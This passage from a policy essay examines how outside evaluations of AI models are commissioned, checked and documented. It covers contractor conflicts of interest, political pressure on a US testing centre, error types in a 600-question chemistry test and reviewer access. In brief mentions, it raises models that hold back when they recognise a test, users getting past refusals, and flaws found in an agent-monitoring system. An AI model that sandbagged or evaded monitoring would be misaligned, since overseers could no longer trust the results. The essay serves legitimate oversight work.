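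Two other teams used the same letters from lawyers to try to create this kind of bias, and only one succeeded. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes both attempts and reports a new experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students. Participants received a letter and a phone summary from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, then read about an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse.

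The three groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more weight on evidence against the child's account than the group working for the victim's lawyer did. The court's group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either. A structured method for comparing hypotheses did not reduce the bias.

The court is the closest equivalent to an agency that has no stake in the answer. Its letter set out the evidence on both sides, and an AI agency could write its instructions to contractors in the same way. But the groups were so small that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The participants also received only a €5 or €7 voucher or course credit, so they depended on the client much less than an evaluator hoping for a contract worth millions.

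The later studies therefore make it harder to predict how large the bias will be, but they don't show that it is absent. I expect an AI contractor's judgements to lean towards a client with a clear preference, though probably less on a test with fixed answers than in red-teaming.

### Scale's ties to Meta

Scale AI, which built DualChem with CAISSI, has ties to Meta, an AI developer. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake without voting rights. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. OpenAI, which competes with Meta, then phased out its work with Scale.

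This tie could push a DualChem score up or down. A high score on dual-use chemistry suggests that a model is capable, which helps to sell it, but also that it could be dangerous, which might bring restrictions. Meta could therefore prefer a high score at one time and a low one at another. A reviewer who looked only for unusually low scores for Meta's models might miss a bias toward high ones.

Chemists with no ties to Scale or Meta could check the grading by regrading a sample of answers with the models' names removed. If the scores of Meta's models changed much more than those of other models, Scale would have to explain why. Regrading would not show whether Scale had put more effort into getting good answers from some models than from others. To check that, somebody would have to run the models again.

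Ties to a company can also bring useful information. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, discuss a safety study of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles. Waymo's involvement gave the researchers the mileage data needed to calculate crash rates, which public crash databases lack. Lin and colleagues argue that a company's involvement does not by itself make a study invalid, but that the study's methods should be transparent and other researchers should replicate it where they can. An AI agency that refused every contractor with a developer tie could also lose people who know how the models work.

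### A small pool of evaluators

Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had plenty of them. In the first year, 42 firms together offered to do more audits than the experiment needed. Specialised AI evaluators are much scarcer. DSIT received 18 bids for its large contract on cyber and autonomous capabilities, but only one for the review of AISI's risk methods.

The same organisations also serve several kinds of client. SecureBio works for the European Commission and the US testing centre, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used its biological tests on their own models. It might displease a developer that buys its tests by reporting that a model is dangerous, or disappoint a regulator by reporting that the model is safe. These pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because they could make an evaluator cautious about any clear finding or lead it to favour whichever client matters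 more that year.

A small market might encourage honesty in two ways. An agency with no other supplier can't easily punish a contractor for bad news. A well-known evaluator also has a reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can strengthen this motive. But they add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

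Frequent rotation would be hard in such a market. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business. An AI evaluator has a similar problem, because it has to build secure infrastructure and learn a regulator's risk model. A three-year contract like FAR.AI's may therefore be sensible, but it makes random rechecking more important.

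### Political pressure on CAISSI

CAISI has had little stable leadership in 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of its parent institute has also served as acting director of CAISI.

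The White House has become more involved over the same period. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. Cairncross was also among the officials who reportedly told the centre to pause its public reports in June.

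In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. Critics worried that this would politicise decisions on subjects such as bioweapons, and that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement may be harder to check than a formal one because it need not leave a record of who asked for what.

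Others argued that being closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence matters because an evaluator is not much use if no senior official listens to it. The centre also needs the money. Its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and a contract the size of DSIT's, at £5 million, would use up more than half of it. With so little funding, the centre may have to rely on partners that work without a fee, such as Scale, even if they have ties to developers.

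Both sides could be right, because close access to the White House lets CAISSI warn the President quickly but also lets the President's staff see an awkward result before anyone else. It would help if CAISSI had to publish at least its total scores and methods on a fixed timetable. Its staff could then work closely with the White House without the White House deciding which results the public sees.

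Political pressure can also have an effect without changing the contractor's work. Officials can choose the subject of the test, set a threshold that no current model will reach, or keep the report secret. The public could then get a false impression even if the contractor's report is entirely accurate.

### An agency with no motive to look

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes models that someone has secretly trained to favour a particular person or institution. In FAI's account, the executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign government, because either could harm it, but little reason to look for loyalty to itself.

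AI companies also depend on the executive branch. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, grants or withholds export licences for the chips that developers need. A company might adjust its model to suit officials without anyone asking it to.

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress. In another version of the essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. In the meantime, FAI wants independent researchers to test the commercial models that many government offices use.

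The argument about motive is convincing, but it isn't evidence that any model has such a loyalty, and FAI gives no example of one. An evaluator that answers to Congress would also face political pressure. If the President's opponents controlled Congress, they might welcome a finding of bias in the President's favour. The forensic experiment suggests that evaluators on opposing sides can both produce slanted findings. Two opposing evaluators would still be more useful than one if both had to examine the same evidence and explain where they disagreed.

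### Conflicts of interest and distorted results

A conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to prefer one finding over another. It distorts a result only if the evaluator would have reported something different without it. Meta's stake in Scale is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that any DualChem score is wrong.

The reports on CAISSI describe a halt to publication and a fear that officials might alter findings, but they don't identify any altered finding. There is also no evidence that Scale or SecureBio changed a government result to please a client. I don't know of a documented case of a distorted government AI evaluation, but that isn't very reassuring, because few people have been able to look for one.

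Suppose governments order 20 evaluations and clients' preferences distort two of them. If reviewers recheck one evaluation at random and have a 50% chance of recognising a distortion when they see it, the expected number of discoveries is

$$20 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.05.$$

The public record would probably show no distorted evaluations, just as it would if all 20 were honest. In Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factories already agreed that the audits were unreliable, but nobody knew that 29% of the readings were falsely reported as compliant until someone repeated the measurements.

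An agency could cheaply measure how much its own expectations affect graders. It could give two groups of graders the same anonymous answers, tell one group that it suspects the model is dangerous and the other that it expects the model to be safe, and compare the grades. If the two groups' scores differed by more than chance would explain, the agency would know how much its expectations could change a result. The graders would need to agree beforehand that some assignments might contain misleading information.

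## What a reviewer must see to find each kind of error

The three positions also differ on how much a reviewer needs to see. People who trust the agency's safeguards would release the report and perhaps a few sample questions, while people who favour openness would release nearly everything. What a reviewer needs depends on the error, because different errors show up in different records. A reviewer can tell from a score and the number of questions whether a test was too short, but not whether the answer key was wrong.

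| Error | What went wrong | What the reviewer must see |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The test has too few questions to support the conclusion | The score and the number of questions |
| Wrong key or grading | Right answers lost marks, or wrong ones gained them | Item-level data, with the questions, key and rubric |
| Weak elicitation | The model could have done better | Prompts, tools, settings and transcripts, and often the model itself |
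| Selective reporting | The contractor ran more tests than it reported | The plan from before testing, and a record of every run |
| Wrong test | The questions don't measure the risk | The risk model and the reasons for the test's design |

### One score and five possible faults

Suppose a contractor writes 600 secret chemistry questions, and a model gets 402 of them right, or 67%. The agency has decided to restrict any model that scores 70% or more, so it leaves this one alone. (The size and score match DualChem's, but the threshold and all the faults below are invented.)

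The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the model's underlying score could be from 63% to 71%. A reviewer who has only the report can tell that the model may belong above the threshold. The contractor would have needed about 950 questions to tell 67% from 70% with the usual 95% confidence.

Suppose that 6% of the answer key is wrong, which is 36 questions. If the model answered all 36 correctly and lost the marks, its true score is 73%. If it gave the key's wrong answer every time, its true score is 61%. The first case is closer to what usually happens, because a good model will answer most of the 36 correctly. If it never matched a wrong key, all 402 of its marks came from the 564 sound questions, and it scored 71% on those. Expanding the test to 6,000 questions of the same quality would shrink the sampling error to about one point, but 6% of the key would still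 be wrong.

A reviewer can use item-level data to decide which questions to check. If the five strongest models all gave the same answer to a question and were all marked wrong, the reviewer should check the answer key first. A statistician could list these questions without knowing any chemistry, and a chemist would then need to read only those. This method misses questions where the models make the same mistake as the key, so the reviewer should also check some random questions.

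A random sample can also limit how bad the key might be. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the chance that 60 random questions would include none of them is about

$$(1 - 0.05)^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

A reviewer who checks 60 of the 600 questions and finds no error can say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the answer key is wrong. In this example, where 36 answers are wrong, the reviewer would have a 98% chance of finding at least one.

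That limit is less reassuring when the score is close to the threshold. Thirty wrong answers, or 5%, could still raise a score from 67% to 72%. To get the limit below 1%, the reviewer would have to check about 235 questions and find no errors. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong answer. A reviewer who notices only half of them can rule out only error rates above about 10%, rather than above 5%.

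Suppose instead that the answer key has no errors, but the contractor limited the length of the model's answers, which cut off 48 of them before they reached a conclusion. The automatic grader marked all 48 wrong. A reviewer with the transcripts would see this within minutes. Without the limit, the model would have scored 73% if it had done as well on those questions as on the other 552.

The reviewer should also find out how the contractor counted refusals. A model that refuses 60 questions may be able to answer them, and a user who gets past its safeguards could get those answers. Unlike refusals, other kinds of weak elicitation don't show up in the transcripts. To find out what the model would have done with a better prompt, a calculator or ten attempts, someone has to run it again.

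With selective reporting, every number in the report can be accurate. Suppose the contractor ran the whole test five times and reported the lowest score. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of five will average about 1.7 points below the model's typical score. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their plan before testing begins, and a reviewer who has that plan can see that it specified one run or an average of five. The reviewer also needs a log of what the contractor actually did.

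A reviewer cannot easily tell whether such a log is complete, but the developer's server records or its bill to the contractor would provide a separate count of queries. If the log contains 600 queries and the bill is for 3,000, the contractor should be asked about the other 2,400.

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still have the last fault. Lin and colleagues give an example from driverless cars. California made companies report how far their test cars drove and how often the automated system disengaged. People used these figures to compare the companies' safety, although each company chose its own vehicles and routes, and the reports left out private roads and simulations. A company that tested on quiet streets could look safer than one that tested in city traffic, even if both reported every event correctly.

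The 600 chemistry questions could fail in the same way. Suppose that, according to the risk model, the main obstacle for an amateur is obtaining a particular ingredient, but only 20 questions are about that step. The overall score then depends almost entirely on the other 580 questions, and a separate score on the 20 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A reviewer could count the relevant questions in an hour, but only with access to the risk model.

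Lin and colleagues propose that, before interpreting any data, evaluators write down which ability they want to measure, under what conditions, and compared with what. For a dangerous capability, this document would be among the most sensitive records because it explains how someone could cause harm. It might also be classified, and the agency could then refuse to show it to the reviewer looking for this fault.

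Faults can also offset each other. An overgenerous grader and weak elicitation could together produce a score that looks right, as two errors may have done in the jack mackerel estimate. A reviewer who finds and corrects only one of them could make the score less accurate.

### What deeper access to the model adds

Most outside evaluators send prompts to a model and read its answers through an API, a connection for other people's software. Researchers call this black-box access. A reviewer with this access can ask the 600 questions again if the developer still offers the same version.

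In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for many rigorous audits. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum issued AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need at least the freedom to send any queries they like, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

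In practice, evaluators were slow to get deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that they mostly have the same access as the public, apart from a few limited pilots that go further, and that they depend on the company's goodwill.

Each further level of access would help with a different question about the 67% score:

- With a version that lacks the usual safeguards, the reviewer can separate what the model knows from what it refuses to say.
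- By inspecting and changing the model's internal state while it answers, the reviewer can look for signs that it recognises the test and holds back.
- With the weights, the reviewer can train the model further on harmless chemistry and see how much the score rises. This gives an idea of what a well-equipped thief of the weights could achieve.
- With the source code and hosting infrastructure, the reviewer can check that the contractor tested the same model and filters that customers use.
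- With an employee's access, the reviewer can also read internal test results and question the people who trained the model.

Most of the debate about access concerns what developers should show evaluators, but a reviewer of a contractor's work also needs the contractor's records. A reviewer with the model's weights but no item-level data could study the model for a month and still not know that 36 of the answers in the contractor's key were wrong.

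*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should have employee-like access, working inside a developer's offices with its internal systems, staff and documents. Most of the paper's authors worked at GovAI, which is also a subcontractor in the Commission's CBRN consortium, so their employer could benefit from wider access.

They describe two early attempts. In March 2026 one person from the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis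 to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In the OpenAI investigation, evaluators could read transcripts that no outsider normally sees, but they couldn't ask the model questions, as any paying customer can with a public model. Rating access on a single scale from shallow to deep would hide this difference. A report should list what the evaluators could and couldn't access, so that a later reviewer knows which faults the evaluators had no way to find.

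Embedded work also creates a problem for later reviewers. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators may take off the premises, which protects the developer's secrets. But the evidence behind a finding would then stay in the developer's offices. One answer would be to keep a copy of the evidence there that neither the developer nor the evaluator can alter or delete alone.

### Whether a later reviewer inherits the Commission's access

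Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755 entitles the European Commission to every kind of access on the list above, up to whatever the developer's own employees have, as long as it is appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and conditions. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer can't comply by providing a connection too slow to finish the test. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

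The AI Act mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), commenting on a draft of the regulation in April, welcomed the draft's longer list because it would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over what the Commission may demand. The institute argued that access to weights and infrastructure, both of which the final text kept, is particularly important for risks that testing through an API can't reveal.

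The Commission can require the developer to switch off its logs to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This helps keep the questions secret, but it leaves the contractor's log as the only record of how often the contractor ran the test, with no separate count of queries that could expose selective reporting. A careful agency would replace the missing count by sending every query through a computer it controls and keeping its own log.

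Article 2 does not mention later reviewers. The access belongs to the Commission, and its experts can use it because they evaluate on the Commission's behalf. A second expert appointed by the Commission to repeat the measurement could presumably get the same access, perhaps after a new decision. But a reviewer chosen by an audit office or an oversight body would have no claim to it unless the Commission also appointed that reviewer as one of its own experts, so the Commission could veto the choice.

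A second expert might also arrive too late to examine the tested version of the model. The Commission's decision must set a time limit for the developer to provide access, but Article 2 doesn't require the developer to keep that version afterwards. If the developer no longer has it, even an expert with an employee's full rights couldn't examine it. The Commission may be able to solve this by making preservation a condition of its decision, although the article doesn't say so explicitly.

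Article 3 requires experts to keep the sensitive information they receive through their appointment available to the Commission, which could then pass it to a second expert. This requirement covers what the developer gave the first expert, but it does not clearly cover what the first expert produced, such as the questions, the grades and the abandoned runs.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, which failed to give the state's Auditor General adequate data, used a computer system called MiDAS to process claims and look for fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, in 2015 the system accused 40,000 people with valid claims of receiving improper payments, and many had to pay money back. Its error rate reached 93%, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action over the accusations.

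The system was still running during the pandemic, when the agency paid out about $40 billion. Legislators asked the state's Auditor General to investigate. In January 2023 the auditors reported that an estimated $10.2 billion had gone to people who were or may have been ineligible. They also criticised the agency for not adequately answering their questions about waivers, which let people keep money they should not have received.

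Kalkar and colleagues connect the agency's poor answers with its dependence on FAST Enterprises. They take their account from *Algorithm Auditing Policies Rest on Flawed Assumptions About Public Sector Systems* by Escher, Banovic and Green (2026).

The agency explained its difficulties differently. Its director, Julia Dale, said in WKAR's *Report finds UIA ineffective in processing unemployment claims during pandemic* (2023) that the staff who understood the waivers were still busy processing them and that the old system restricted what they could do. The agency said in a press release, *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), that it had cooperated with the auditors for 19 months. In its December 2023 reply to another audit, *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), it cited "vendor dependence" as a reason for slow changes to the system, but not for unanswered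 questions.

The contractor's control of the data was therefore probably one of several causes, along with old software and a shortage of staff. An AI agency could easily have all three problems. If only the contractor's software can open the item-level data, the agency has to ask the contractor for help whenever a reviewer has a question, including questions about the contractor's mistakes. Michigan bought a replacement system from Deloitte for $78 million and announced easier access to its own data as one of the advantages.

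Other auditors have had to go to court. *Access Denied* (2025), which sorts audits of algorithms by what the auditors could see, mentions Koulish and Evans's 2021 audit of the system that US immigration authorities use to classify people by risk. Koulish and Evans had no direct access to the system's workings, but they obtained the individual records through court orders and could compare its classifications with what the records showed. A court order takes too long for a model that the developer will replace in two months.

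### Checking without disclosure

An agency has four main ways to let a reviewer find many of these errors without publishing the questions, and it can combine them.

| Method | What it can expose | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure room | Wrong keys and grades, elicitation faults visible in transcripts | Faults that appear only when someone runs the model, runs missing from the log |
| Cleared reviewer | The same, plus a test that doesn't fit a classified risk model | Mistakes that the few cleared specialists all share |
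| Sampled questions | Widespread errors in the key | Rare or clustered errors, and every other kind of fault |
| Sealed copies | Later changes to the plan, questions, data or model | Anything that was already wrong or missing when the contractor sealed them |

The reviewer reads the records in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection, and leaves with notes that the agency has checked. That check is necessary, but an agency could use it to remove an embarrassing finding as well as a dangerous detail. Charnock and colleagues propose a rule for developers that would suit agencies too. The developer may redact only sensitive information, and the evaluator keeps control of the text and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

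Reviewers in such a room also lack their usual software and colleagues. The agency can help by giving them invented data in the same format beforehand, so that they can write and test their analysis at home. The agency can then run it on the real data. If the room has a connection to the model, reviewers can try other prompts and look for weak elicitation, which reading alone will not fully reveal.

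Security clearance lets a reviewer see the risk model even when it is classified. It also reassures agencies that worry about leaks, which are a serious concern for developers too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a taskforce on the security risks of letting outsiders use frontier models. But clearance can take months, and the government decides who gets it. For a narrow subject, the only cleared specialists may be people who helped write the risk model.

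Sampling requires the least trust in the reviewer because most of the questions stay secret. The reviewer should choose the question numbers only after the contractor has fixed the answer key, so that nobody can correct those questions beforehand. A random sample can still miss clustered errors. If one author wrote 40 questions about a single technique and got half of the answers wrong, a random sample of 60 questions would include only about four of that author's questions on average, and would miss all 20 mistakes about 12% of the time. Drawing a few questions from every author and subject reduces this risk.

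A sealed copy lets a reviewer look for errors later. Before the first run, the contractor gives a third party an encrypted copy of the plan, questions, answer key and grading code, and adds the model's answers and grades afterwards. It also publishes a hash of each file, a short string of characters calculated from the contents. Changing a single letter of the file would produce a different hash, so a reviewer who opens the copy two years later can confirm that it is the original. The contractor should add random characters to each file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, someone could guess the wording of a short file and use the hash to confirm the guess.

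The developer could keep its own sealed copy of the model and publish a hash of the weights, which reveals nothing useful about them. The hash would prove that a later reviewer was using the same weights. Using the same weights might not reproduce the test, however, because the result can also depend on filters, serving software and the tools the model used. If the model could search the web during the original test, the web will have changed by the time of the review.

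These methods work best together. An agency could seal the records of every evaluation, have a reviewer check a sample of questions from each, and open the secure room when a score is close to the threshold or the reviewer finds errors in the sample. In the chemistry example, these steps would probably reveal the wrong key, the unfinished answers and the missing runs. They would reveal the poor match with the risk model only if the agency put the risk model in the room. The reviewer would still need the live model to find out whether a better prompt would have raised the score.

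### Records that a contract should secure

All these methods depend on the contractor having kept the evidence. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* argues that contracts for public-sector AI systems should guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. A contract for an AI evaluation needs a more specific list:

- The plan, including the threshold, with the date and reason for every later change.
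- The risk model, and a written argument for why these questions measure that risk.
- Every question and its edit history, including discarded drafts, with the key, the rubric and a code for each author.
- Every answer and grade, in a format that ordinary software can open.
- The exact model version, prompts, tools, time limits and other settings, with full transcripts.
- A log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, and the bills or traffic records that confirm it.
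- The analysis code, with the versions of the software it needs.
- The data behind any human baseline, and how the contractor recruited the people who took the test.

Storing this costs very little for a question-based test. If 30 models answer 600 questions five times each, at six kilobytes per answer, the answers take up about half a gigabyte. Transcripts of agents that work for hours are much larger, but storing them would still be a small part of a contract worth millions. Staff time is the main expense, so the contract should set a price for answering a reviewer's questions. Otherwise the contractor can argue, as Michigan's agency did, that its experts have more urgent work.

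The contractor should hand over the records with the report, without waiting for a request, because the programmer who understood the files may have left by the time a dispute begins. The contract also needs a retention period, and the ten years that California will require of AI auditors is a reasonable model.

Secrecy clauses can keep reviewers from seeing the records they need. A contractor that sells the same test to other customers will want to withhold the questions from reviewers, some of whom may be competitors. The contract can limit how reviewers use the questions while still letting them see all of them. The contractor may also have promised a developer to keep transcripts confidential in return for access. The agency should prohibit side agreements that would keep records from a reviewer, and check for existing ones before it signs the contract.

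The contract doesn't bind the developer, so an agency without legal powers over developers has to negotiate for a preserved copy of the model before the test begins, while the developer still wants something from the agency.

Before it makes the last payment, the agency can also test whether the records are good enough by asking someone who had no part in the evaluation to reproduce the 67% from them without calling the contractor. If that person can't, a reviewer two years later won't be able to either.
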